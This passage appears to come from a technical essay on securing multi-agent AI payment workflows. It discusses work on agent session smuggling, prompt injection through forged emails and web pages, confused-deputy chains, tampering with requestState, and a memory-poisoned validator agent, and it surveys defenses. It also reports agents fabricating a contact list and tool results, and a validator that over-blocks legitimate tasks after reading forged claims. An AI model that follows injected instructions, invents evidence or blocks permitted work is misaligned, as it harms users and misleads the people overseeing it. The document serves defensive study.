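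### Instructions smuggled into a valid session

An ownership check doesn't help when the other party to the conversation is hostile. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A client agent sends an ordinary request to a remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra messages, which the client agent treats as part of the job. The remote agent then returns the answer the user expected.

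Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually gave away its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant added requirements to the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not requested. Both times, an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary.

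Unlike a planted email, a hostile agent can read each reply and adjust its next message to mislead the other agent. Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in A2A, since any protocol that keeps context from earlier turns has the same problem, and it hadn't seen the attack in the wild when it published its report. Two demonstrations show that the attack can work, but they don't give a success rate or show how other models would respond.

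Unit 42 thought MCP was less exposed because its servers usually handle isolated calls and don't run a language model. That distinction is weaker now, because an apparent tool may contain an agent, and since July a tool server has been able to answer one call with several consecutive requests for more input.

Unit 42 mainly recommends having a person confirm any sensitive action through a channel the language model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the application's screen or a push notification. It also suggests a "task anchor", where the client agent records the purpose of the original request and ends the session if the other agent's messages drift away from it. The anchor would probably have stopped the share purchase, but it would be less useful against a hostile finance agent, which has a good excuse to ask about bank accounts.

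Limiting the available tools is more dependable than judging the topic. While the assistant waits for market news, software outside the model can block the tool that buys shares, however persuasive the research assistant is.

### MCP without sessions

The July revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol. In earlier versions, the client and server began with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session identifier for the client to send with every later request. A server might keep a shopping cart or an open browser window under that identifier. Now each request includes the protocol version, the client's capabilities and, if the server requires one, a token, and any copy of the server can handle it. According to Model Context Protocol, this was one of the changes developers had requested most.

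Alexander (2026) made the proposal in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. His main objection to sessions was that a server's developer couldn't tell how long one would last. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit, and web applications typically opened one per page load. A shopping cart stored in the session might therefore vanish before the next call or appear in an unrelated conversation. Few servers seem to have relied on sessions anyway. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% didn't reference the session identifier in their own code, and only 2.5% stored application data under it.

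A server that needs to remember something now issues a handle. The bank's payment tool could use one like this:

1. The finance agent calls a function that creates a payment draft, giving the payee, the amount and the invoice number.
2. The tool stores the draft and returns a handle, such as "draft_8f2k".
3. The finance agent's model copies the handle into its next call, which asks the tool to submit the payment.
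4. The tool looks up the draft and pays it.

The protocol has no special field for handles, so to MCP "draft_8f2k" is just a piece of text.

One argument for this design is that people can see which state a call will affect. *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (Madabhushi, 2026) describes a checkout function that takes no arguments because the cart is hidden in the session. Neither the log nor the approval prompt can show what the user is about to buy. With a handle, the call identifies the cart, and the prompt can list what's in it. Handles also let agents choose which state to share. In Alexander's example, several sub-agents add items to one cart while each uses its own browser. A single session can't provide both the shared cart and the separate browsers.

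The other argument is that a request is not trusted just because of the connection it arrives on. Nwodo and Garg list four things developers often relied on the session for: the caller's identity, the permissions granted so far, the link between related calls, and the ownership of stored data. Relying on the session was risky even before July. Alexander notes that MCP's Python developer kit matched requests to sessions by session identifier alone, so any logged-in user who had somebody else's identifier could take over that session.

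Older protocol versions will remain in use for a while, because a client can still use them with a server that hasn't upgraded. A reviewer therefore has to check which version each hop uses. Where a hop uses an older version, the server should check the owner of the session identifier on every request, just as it would for a handle.

### Checking who may use a handle

Handles are vulnerable because they pass through the language model's context, which can also contain other people's text. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that a handle works as a valid credential for an attacker who can plant or read it through prompt injection. For example, a malicious support ticket might lead an agent to reveal one.

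The security guidance from Model Context Protocol covers the same attack. It forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing each record under a key that combines two values:

user ID : handle

The server takes the user ID from the verified token, never from anything the caller typed. If another customer presents "draft_8f2k", the server searches under that customer's ID and finds nothing. The guidance also recommends random handles that expire.

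With this check, a stolen handle is useless to anyone but its owner, so Kale's title overstates the danger for servers that follow the guidance. But the protocol can't enforce the check because it doesn't distinguish handles from other text, so each server's developer has to add the check to every function that accepts a handle. Nwodo and Garg warn that developers who leave it out only replace the old session attacks with attacks that use forged handles.

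A server without logins can't check who owns a handle, so Alexander's proposal treats the handle as a bearer token, with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. That may be secure enough for a shopping cart, but it isn't secure enough for a payment.

The ownership check also can't catch a wrong handle if the user owns that record too. If the employee has two payment drafts open, the model could submit the wrong one by mistake or because of a planted instruction. Madabhushi suggests giving each record a readable label and repeating it in every reply, so that a person can notice if it's the wrong record. Madabhushi also advises returning the same error whether a record doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, since different messages would let an attacker find out which handles are real.

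An agent can also lose a handle when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which leaves the draft on the server with nothing pointing to it. Alexander says that current models reliably carry identifiers such as file paths from one call to the next, but that summarised conversations are harder. Sessions didn't solve this problem either, since a model that loses its earlier results also loses the record of what was in a session's cart.

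Task IDs raise the same problem for long-running jobs. Model Context Protocol explains that servers should tie each task to the caller's authorization, but that many can't, which leaves the task ID as the only protection. In July, MCP moved tasks into an optional extension and removed the command that listed them all, because without sessions servers had no safe way to decide whose tasks to include.

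*The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, by the AI security testing company Mindgard, found that the proposal for the extension had required servers to check who is asking for a task, but the published text left this out. A server can therefore follow the extension and still give a task to the wrong client. The text requires callers to declare that they support tasks, but Mindgard points out that this doesn't establish that they own the task they're asking about. Mindgard thinks the omission was probably accidental. Developers can and should add the check themselves.

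### An approval for one payment, spent on another

A system can check the right things too early and then act on them after they have changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Lotfi and colleagues list eleven weaknesses in A2A, including one such gap that involves concurrent access while a task is running.

In the invoice example, the employee approves a payment of €4,200 to the supplier's account. The finance agent stores "payment approved", then sends the bank an order for €42,000, or for €4,200 to a different account. The approval is genuine, and the employee had the right to give it, but it was for another payment.

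MCP's new method for requesting input includes a way to close this gap. As Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes it, a tool that needs confirmation ends the call and waits for the caller to try again:

1. The finance agent asks the bank's payment tool to pay €4,200.
2. The tool returns a question for the user and a string called "requestState", which records where it stopped. The tool doesn't have to store anything itself.
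3. The finance agent collects the answer and repeats its original request, attaching the answer and the string.
4. The tool reads the string and continues from where it stopped.

The caller holds the string between steps, so a malicious caller can change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a file-deletion tool whose string records "step 1" and the names of three files. The attacker returns a string with "step 2" and the name of a system file, and the tool skips the confirmation and deletes that file.

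The specification therefore requires servers to treat the string as something an attacker may have written. If the string affects permissions or the tool's actions, the server must protect it with a keyed hash or authenticated encryption, and reject it if the check fails. The protected part should include the caller's identity, a short expiry time, the name of the operation, and a digest (a hash) of the important arguments. For the payment, the digest could be:

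d = HASH(operation, payee account, amount, currency, invoice number)

When the finance agent repeats its request, the bank's tool recalculates d from the arguments it has just received. If the amount has changed from €4,200 to €42,000, the two digests won't match, and the tool refuses the payment. The bank's developers have to choose which arguments count as important. If they forget the payee account, the finance agent can still change it.

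If the request contains only a handle, such as "draft_8f2k", the digest covers the handle but not the draft, so somebody could edit the draft after the approval without changing d. The bank can lock the draft when it asks for approval, or include the draft's contents in the digest.

The digest doesn't prevent repeated use either, so the specification requires servers to enforce single use where it matters. For a payment, the bank's tool must keep a record of used approvals, so it can't be completely stateless.

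A valid string also doesn't prove that the employee answered the question. The "yes" comes from the finance agent, which could have made it up. The bank needs to get the employee's approval through a channel that the finance agent doesn't control and tie it to the same digest.

### Seven checks before the money moves

A consistency check runs these tests together as close to the action as possible, because a longer delay leaves more time for something to change. The check belongs in a policy enforcement point outside the model.

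| Check | What to establish | For the €4,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The stored record belongs to this caller and to the person it acts for | The draft and the approval both name this employee, and the finance agent is calling |
| Task | The approval belongs to this task | It names this payment task, not last month's |
| Audience | The token and the approval are meant for this service | Both name the bank's payment tool |
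| Freshness | Nothing has expired, and nobody has cancelled | The approval is a few minutes old and the employee hasn't withdrawn it |
| Exact arguments | The action matches what the person approved | The account, amount, currency and invoice number give the same digest |
| Sequence | The earlier steps are complete and this one hasn't already run | The invoice matches an order, the employee has approved, and no payment has gone out |
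| Tool definition | The tool is the same one that somebody reviewed | The hash of its description and input fields hasn't changed |

The tool-definition check guards against what Unit 42 calls a rug pull, where a tool server or agent turns malicious after customers trust it. The finance company can store a hash of the payment tool's description when its staff first review it, and stop for a new review if the hash changes. The check doesn't detect changes to the tool's code if the description stays the same.

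The bank can't run all seven checks alone. It can check the token's audience and freshness, the exact arguments, and whether it has already paid. It can check the owner only if the token names the employee. The finance company has to match the approval to the task and watch for changes to the tool. The employer has to confirm that the invoice matches an order, because the other two companies can't see its purchasing records.

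Suppose the employee approves the payment at 10:00, and at 10:05 a forged email with new bank details leads the assistant to change the draft. The exact-arguments check fails, so no money moves. If the employee instead cancels at 10:03, the freshness check fails, provided the cancellation has reached the bank. If the finance agent gets no reply and sends the order again, the sequence check finds the completed payment and prevents a second one.

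But if the forged email arrives at 9:55, the employee may approve the forged account number, and the payment will pass all seven checks, because they show only that the bank is doing what the employee approved. To catch the forgery, the employer has to compare the account number with its supplier records before asking for approval, or phone the supplier.

The checks will sometimes block legitimate payments too. An approval may expire while the employee is at lunch, and even a small correction to the amount requires a new approval. These delays are acceptable for a payment of €4,200. For a mailbox search, checking the owner, the audience and the freshness is probably enough.

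### Signing every step

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) builds several of these checks into every call. Each agent and tool has its own signing key. The caller signs its request, the arguments, and the ID of the applicable policy, and a policy enforcement point on the receiving side verifies all of this before the tool runs. The system protects state between steps in three ways.

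The first is a sequence number in every signed request. The receiver rejects any request whose number isn't higher than the last one it processed, so somebody who records the €4,200 order can't successfully send it again. Applied strictly, this rule also rejects a legitimate request that arrives after a higher-numbered one, so agents that make several calls at once would need a separate counter for each stream of calls.

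The system also links the history of a session in a hash chain. At step i, it calculates:

hᵢ = HASH(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ stateᵢ ‖ sequenceᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so if somebody edits the approval recorded at step 3, the stored hashes no longer match from step 3 onwards.

When a tool finishes, it signs a statement, or attestation, that the policy for a later tool can require. In the paper's example, an agent can write a report only after an analysis, and email it only once it is complete. For the invoice, the payment tool could require signed statements that the invoice matches an order and that the employee approved it. A model couldn't pass this check just by claiming that these steps happened. The sample policies name only the step that must come first, so a payment policy would also have to compare the approved account and amount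 with those in the order.

Rajagopalan and Rao tested the system on 174 cases covering 11 attack patterns. It blocked every attack and no legitimate requests. It also stopped their re-creations of two real attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on a GitHub MCP server. Creating a signature took about 0.1 milliseconds, and all the checks on a local tool call took less than 1 millisecond. Optional checks that use a language model added between 150 and 500 milliseconds.

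The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 174 cases repeat 18 attack variants across different frameworks and configurations. The developers also wrote the tests themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, the company behind the system. They identified eight categories of attack but tested only six. One of the two they left out was attacks between agents, which matters most for the assistant and the finance agent. For that category, they relied on the argument that each enforcement point verifies requests independently.

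The guarantees also rest on large assumptions: that the checking code works correctly, that agents can't bypass it, and that the central service storing keys and policies is trustworthy. One company can arrange this for its own agents, but in the invoice example, the employer, the finance company and the bank would all have to trust the same service or find a way to connect their own services.

The hash chain can reveal that somebody altered the history afterwards. But if the assistant reads a forged email at step 2, the forged account number becomes part of the history and every hash still matches. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore go too far when they also credit the chain with defeating injected content.

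## Checking what another agent says before acting on it

Like a hash chain, a signature on a message between agents doesn't show that the content is true. The finance agent can verify that a message came from the employer's assistant and that nobody changed it on the way. But the assistant may have copied a false claim from a web page or a forged email, its model may have hallucinated the claim, or an attacker may control the assistant.

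In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) describes a case similar to the invoice example, in which one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The first agent says that a person named Alice approved refunds up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular server. The second agent can authenticate the first, but the signature proves only that the first agent made these claims, not that they are true. Ghosh adds that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so an agent's messages can be wrong even if nobody has attacked it.

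Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person contact list. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file named like an exported mailing list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Nobody had impersonated anybody, so better authentication wouldn't have helped.

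### Sender, source and permission

Before the finance agent acts on a message, somebody has to answer three separate questions:

1. Who sent this? A signature, or a token tied to the sender's key, can answer that.
2. Where did the content come from? The account number may come from the employee, the company's supplier records or a stranger's email. The sender's credential doesn't show which.
3. Does it permit the action? Someone with authority over the money must have allowed this payment, under a rule that software can check.

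Surapani and colleagues track permission and origin in two separate graphs of the same system. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where each piece of text came from and where it can go. The mailbox appears in both, because the assistant needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. At every tool call, the enforcement point should use the delegation graph to check what authority is available, and the provenance graph to check whether the origin of the text behind the request allows that authority to be used.

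*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the related point that contextual information can inform a decision without granting authority. The assistant can use the supplier's email to learn about an invoice and its amount, but not as approval to pay it.

Language models don't reliably distinguish these questions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave models tasks such as paying an expense claim after receiving a message that somebody had approved it. Each task had two versions, identical except for a hidden record that made the approval true in one and false in the other. In a study of 24 tasks, adding authenticated delegation to the message made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the sensitive action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the approval was false. For Nemotron 3 Super, the increase was 33 to 38 points. Both increases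 were similar when the approval was true.

The models couldn't have spotted the false approvals because they saw the same text both times, so the result measures how much more readily a model acts when a message carries a credential. The effect isn't universal. In a separate test that presented a verified identity without any delegated authority, Claude stayed at 0% and Llama 4 Maverick at 98%, while Nemotron fell from 50% to 0%.

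A software check in front of the tool is more predictable than a model's judgment. In another of their tests, Nemotron requested the sensitive action in 52% of the cases where the proof of authorization was invalid, and Llama did so in 54%. The check blocked all of those requests, as designed.

A valid proof can still support a false claim if an attacker controls enough of the signers. Zhu and colleagues call the smallest number the attacker needs the authority cut:

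κ = min |Q|, taken over every group Q whose signatures are enough

κ is one if a single manager can approve a payment, and two if any two of three managers must sign. This assumes that every signer has a separate key, so two agents that share a key count as one signer. Requiring more signatures may also block legitimate actions. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead with only 0.8% of legitimate actions.

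### How a request to read becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues trace a confused deputy through a chain of agents in six steps:

1. A user authorizes the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The agent passes this to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit.
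5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The service at the end authenticates its caller, but it can't tell that text in an email led the agent beyond what the user had allowed.

Every credential here is genuine, as in Hardy's original case. The chain fails at step 4, where permission to read turns into a request to pay. A read-only token would have stopped the payment if the finance sub-agent had no broader credential of its own.

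Reid and colleagues think agents are particularly prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They recommend a new authorization check before each privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. An earlier agent's output should never count as proof of authorization.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy in symbols. Let R be the set of access permissions, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target at a user's request and:

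(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

An agent may have access that its user lacks. For example, suppose an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission when it should have used the employee's.

Software can easily check this condition if the user's identity reaches the tool, and the check would catch an intern who asks the finance agent for a payment. But comparing the user's permissions with the agent's won't catch the malicious email in the six-step attack if the user has the right to make payments. Siu and colleagues would classify that attack as indirect prompt injection, which they define as occurring when the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's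 task. Dantuluri and Sundi use "confused deputy" for this case too.

The €4,200 invoice is harder still, because the employee did ask for a payment. If a forged email supplies a new account number, paying that account looks like part of the task. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which text on a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment method to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But their combined formula accepts the instruction, because its source check allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, and they say that this purchase does.

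*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) offers a way to separate the two cases. Its system, IntentCap, builds a short-lived permission from the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's definition and the runtime environment. Each source may fill in only its own fields, and the permission can only narrow what the user authorized. A language model drafts the permission, and ordinary software checks it before the agent acts.

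For the invoice, the system could take the invoice number from the email, but it would have to take the account number from the employer's supplier records. In the system's own evaluation, it blocked the violations tested and rejected no legitimate actions. Someone still has to decide which source may supply each field, and a mistake with the account number would let the forged one through.

### Labels and evidence that travel with a message

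Rules about sources work only if software tracks where each piece of text came from. Surapani and colleagues propose labelling everything that enters a model's context as, for example, a user instruction, a tool response or a stored memory. The enforcement point can then evaluate an action by the authority of the source behind it instead of guessing whether the text is malicious. They also propose requiring fresh authorization before an agent that has read untrusted content writes or sends anything.

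For data passed between companies, Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, in which each piece of data keeps a tag showing its origin through every handoff. In the AI Village, a tag would have shown that Sonnet had created the mailing-list file itself.

Labels are hard to preserve when a model rewrites text. If the assistant condenses ten emails into a paragraph, software can't easily tell which email a phrase came from. Surapani and colleagues list this as an open problem. A cautious designer can give the whole summary the label of its least trusted source, but then almost everything the assistant writes about the mailbox becomes untrusted. The finance company also has to treat any label the assistant attached as just another claim by the assistant.

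Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), deals with that last difficulty by having a separate service keep the records. The agent's tool calls go through this service, which holds the signing keys and adds each call to a log that the agent can't edit. When the agent makes a claim in a message, it attaches the supporting log records. The receiver checks them and reaches one of three verdicts: the records prove the claim, the evidence is insufficient, or the claim is malformed or contradicts the records.

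The agent's own claim never counts as proof. To prove that the employee approved €4,200, the assistant would have to attach a record of the approval, which the service writes only after it receives an authenticated answer from the employee.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of which were false in some way. PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, let 76 through with a warning that a claim was unproven, and wrongly accepted ten. Plain A2A, which doesn't check claims, accepted all 712. In all ten of PCM's errors, the sender cited a pass from software tests that had since failed after the code changed. An approval that the employee has since cancelled could get through in the same way, so the bank would still need to check that a stored approval is current.

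Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the low error rate needs independent confirmation. The guarantee also depends on the logging service. If the employer runs it, the finance company has to trust the employer to run it honestly and keep it out of the assistant's reach. And PCM doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from requesting anything its permissions already cover.

### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

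Some pipelines use another agent to review requests before they are carried out. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens if an attacker gets past the reviewer. In their pipeline, a supervisor passes each task to a researcher, which gathers information. A validator reviews the request, and an executor carries it out on a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds.

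The first attack, memory poisoning, replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. The executor carried out 100% of the unsafe tasks without authorization checks and none with them.

The checks had two parts. The executor required a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and it also consulted an independent policy that worked out whether the action was permissible. The attacker held the signing key. The team then tried each part alone to find out which one was stopping the attack:

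| Checks in use | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Independent policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token alone gave no protection because the attacker could sign a valid one. Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Signed tokens should still help against an attacker who doesn't have the signing key, but the experiment didn't test that.

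The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because, in the main runs, the policy used the same labels that the team used to score the results, so it could hardly get a task wrong. The team repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and again no unsafe task went ahead. But the same team wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks.

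The team also designed the experiment to bypass the validator, so it can't show how easily an attacker could corrupt a real one. All the tests used one model, a version of Gemma 4, in one framework, and the comparison in the table used only one seed.

The design still has a clear advantage over a reviewing agent. The policy receives only the proposed action and the resources it would touch, not the agents' messages, so a persuasive message can't get a forbidden action approved. The finance company could write a similar rule for the employer's account that allows payments only to approved suppliers, at the account numbers on file, and up to a set amount. An attacker who controlled every agent in the chain still couldn't redirect the €4,200 without also changing the rule or the supplier records.

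### When suspicion blocks real work

In a second attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The validator didn't approve any of the unsafe tasks, so the authorization checks had nothing to stop. But the forged claims also led it to block many legitimate tasks, 49% with the authorization checks on and 59% with them off. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the validator's judgement. An attacker who can't steal from the finance company might still be able to delay its customers' payments this way.

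The team added a filter between the researcher and the validator. The filter is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that someone has already reviewed or approved the task and keep the rest. This cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked from 49% to 7%.

After the filter removed the suspicious text, the validator also approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, and the independent policy stopped all of them. The filter made the pipeline much more useful but the validator slightly less safe, so it is worth using only if a later check can block the unsafe tasks the validator approves.

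The forged approvals in this test were blatant, and subtler ones might get past the filter more often. The estimate of false blocking is also rough, with a 95% interval from 28% to 70% before the filter. A finance company using such a filter would need to receive real approvals as signed records outside the text, because the filter might delete a true statement that the employee had approved the payment.

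Refusing another agent's demand can cost the user money even when the refusal is correct. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then starts sending the application documents. The letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, which the user never agreed to share, and a security monitor stops the process. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is lost and the application is incomplete. A person in that position could have argued with the agency or decided to accept the demand.

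Bhatia and Neuman want the permission itself to include a recovery step in case a later step fails. It's also sensible to run every check that might lead to a refusal before the first irreversible step. For the invoice, that means verifying the supplier's account before the finance agent commits any money.

### Permitted, but never intended

A payment can pass all of these checks and still be one the employee didn't want. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security research, describes this as a mismatch between trust and authorization, because an agent can be allowed to do things it shouldn't do. For example, the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links.

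This can happen without an attacker. Shi and colleagues discuss the Doubao AI Phone. In December 2025, the agent built into the phone's system reportedly caused services such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. Users had told the agent to grab tickets or flash-sale items and had given it permission to simulate taps on the screen, but they hadn't meant for it to get their accounts frozen. It tapped much faster than a person could, so the services took the users for bots.

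Shi and colleagues propose allowing an action only if

trust / risk ≥ θ

Trust depends on where the agent's information came from and how reliable its plan looks. Risk depends on how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far the damage could spread. The system's designer chooses the threshold, θ. For the phone, the researchers calculate 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, well below their threshold of 1.2, so the system would have blocked the rapid tapping. But they chose these values themselves, already knowing how the incident turned out, so the calculation only illustrates the idea.

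They hope that agents will eventually act with a user's "verified intent". Bhatia and Neuman reply that nobody can verify intent. The bank can confirm that a payment was €4,200, but no system can look up what the employee intended. Feedback doesn't verify intent either, because people often accept results they didn't quite ask for. Designers therefore have no reliable data for choosing θ.

Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting two results separately: a definite pass or fail on the rules, and an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the user's wishes. The harder an action is to reverse, the more confidence the system should require. They warn against asking the user for confirmation too often, because people learn to approve without reading.

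This estimate is also hard to pass from one company to another. Suppose the assistant tells the finance agent that it is 92% confident the employee wants this payment. The finance agent can't check the figure without the conversation it was based on, and sending that conversation would expose the employer's private data. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a score on its own is worse than no score if the receiver trusts it, because engineers tend to treat the number as a fact.

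*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the remaining options into those where a model infers what the user wants and those where people state it themselves through policies and approvals. Inference may be good enough for choosing which emails to search. For a payment, asking the employee is safer, though Surapani and colleagues point out that even a signed approval proves only that someone used the key, not that they understood the consequences.

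Suppose the supplier has sent two invoices for €4,200 each, and the employer disputes one of them. The employee writes "pay the invoice", and the assistant picks the disputed one. The supplier is genuine, the account number is on file, the amount is within the employee's limit and every signature is valid. The employee could catch the mistake if the approval screen showed the invoice number and the dispute, but not if it showed only the supplier's name and the amount.

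## Estimating how risk grows with each integration and each missing check

An employer that trusts an assistant with invoices will probably also want to connect it to other tools, such as a web browser and a file store. Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security software, published a widely repeated estimate of how much risk this adds. Pynt put the risk of exploitation at 9% for an agent with one MCP server, 36% with two, 52% with three and 92% with ten.

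Interpreting these figures takes some probability, because three things grow as a pipeline gets bigger: the number of servers that might be flawed, the number of ways to combine them, and the number of hops where the employee's identity can get lost. The 92% figure for ten servers, for example, is not the chance of a break-in.

### Flaws in separate servers

Suppose each server has a probability p of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, and flaws in different servers are unrelated. The chance that all n servers are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

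P(at least one flawed server) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 9%, this gives about 25% for three servers and 61% for ten. Each new server adds a little less than the one before, from 9 percentage points for the first to about 4 for the tenth.

Real servers don't all have the same p. *Same Name, Different Server*, a September 2026 census of more than 14,000 MCP servers, found high-severity problems in 44.2% of servers that use SSE, a connection method MCP has deprecated, and in 9.3% of servers with no remote connection. The paper suggests that SSE is a sign of older code that gets less maintenance. Adding one neglected server may therefore be worse than adding four well-kept ones.

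Flaws can also be related. If the employer builds ten servers from one template, either all ten lack a login check or none does, depending on whether the template includes it. The chance of at least one flaw is then 9% instead of 61%, but an attacker who finds the flaw gets into all ten servers.

### Combinations of sound servers

An attacker may not need a vulnerable server. Security Boulevard's *Code Execution Through Email* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an email caused Claude to run code through a separate tool. The tester had Claude write the email and improve it after each failed attempt. None of the MCP servers had a vulnerability, but one brought in text from a stranger, another could run commands, and no safeguard separated them.

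Let a be the number of servers that admit untrusted content and b the number that can do damage. If all of them feed the same model, and the model may call any tool after reading anything, the number of dangerous paths is:

paths = a × b

Three servers that admit outside text and four that can do damage give 3 × 4 = 12 paths from outside text to damage. Adding a server that only looks up official exchange rates leaves the count at 12. Adding a web browser that can also submit forms adds one to each group, giving 4 × 5 = 20 paths. The number of servers is a poor guide to risk unless you also know what each one does.

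Stealing data usually requires the ability to read hostile text, read something private, and send it out, so the count has three factors. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes such a case, reported by Snyk Labs, a security research group. One server fetched web pages and another converted files to Markdown, a simple text format. Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to read a local file with the converter and send it to the attacker over the network.

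Four controls failed at once in that case. Nothing kept the page's text from steering later actions, and the agent could use both servers in the same job. The system didn't separate the user's request to summarise a page from permission to open local files. Each call looked normal in the log, so only someone who read the whole sequence could have spotted the theft.

All 12 paths run through the same language model, so the better the model resists planted instructions, the safer every path is. Because the paths' risks aren't independent, the path count can't be turned into a probability by putting n = 12 into the formula for independent flaws.

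*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) measured what happens when an attacker already controls one server. The attack succeeded 47.8% of the time with that server alone, 58.4% with two servers connected, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. These results are close to what you would get if each extra server gave the attacker another 20% chance:

P(success) = 1 − 0.522 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

The formula gives 58%, 67% and 79% for two, three and five servers. Four measurements can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that each added server raises the risk by less than the one before. They don't measure how often an attacker gains control of a server.

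### Errors along a chain

Identity can also get lost a little at a time. If each hop passes on the employee's identity correctly with probability q, and errors at different hops are unrelated, a chain of k hops gets it right with probability:

P(identity correct at the end) = qᵏ

With q = 98%, five hops give about 90% and twenty give about 67%. The 98% is illustrative, and the real value would depend on the systems involved. The formula also assumes that nobody corrects an error further down the chain.

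A missing check matters much more than a slightly unreliable one. If each of the invoice's four hops worked 98% of the time, the product would be 92%. But with the shared API key, the finance company never receives a verifiable name, so q is zero at that hop and the whole product is zero, even if the other three hops improve to 99.9%.

Suppose instead that every hop has a check that catches nine out of ten identity errors and stops those requests. The chance of passing on a wrong identity falls from 2% to 0.2% per hop, which adds up to about 1% over five hops and 4% over twenty. However, more requests stop and need somebody's attention.

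### What another check adds

The same arithmetic works for attacks. If a fraction r of attacks would succeed without a new check, and the check misses a fraction m of those, then a fraction r × m of all attacks still succeeds.

*MCPHunt* (2026) gives one measurement of m. It planted marker values in data and recorded whether the agent passed them to a tool that shouldn't receive them. Over 387 test cases, the unsafe rate was 40.1% without a guard and 4.7% with a software guard that inspected each call. The guard therefore missed about 12% of the unsafe flows.

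That result comes from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Earlier versions of *MCPHunt* claimed consistent results across several models and no loss of useful work on many tasks, but the researchers have withdrawn both claims. They had described the experiment as a replay of recordings when it was a live run.

A written rule for the model prevents far fewer attacks than checks enforced in the protocol. In *Breaking the Protocol*, telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation cut the success rate of attacks across servers from 61.3% to 47.2%, while AttestMCP's protocol checks cut it to 8.7%. With the written rule, 77% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still succeeded, compared with 14% with AttestMCP.

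People often multiply again for a second check. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, it's tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second check misses half of what the first one missed, 5% get through. If it misses everything the first one missed, it adds no protection.

Checks fail together when they rely on the same thing. Safin and colleagues' signed token gave no protection once the attacker held the signing key, and a second check that trusted the same key would have failed too. Two reviewing agents that run the same model may both accept the same forged email. Phoning the supplier is a good second check on an account number only if the phone number doesn't come from the email containing the account number.

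A check's position also determines which paths it covers. A check in front of the payment tool covers every path that ends there, whichever server the hostile text came from, but no path that ends in the file store. Narrower permissions can remove paths. In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker simulation, a compromised sub-agent's reach stayed the same no matter how many tools the company added.

### Where the 92% comes from

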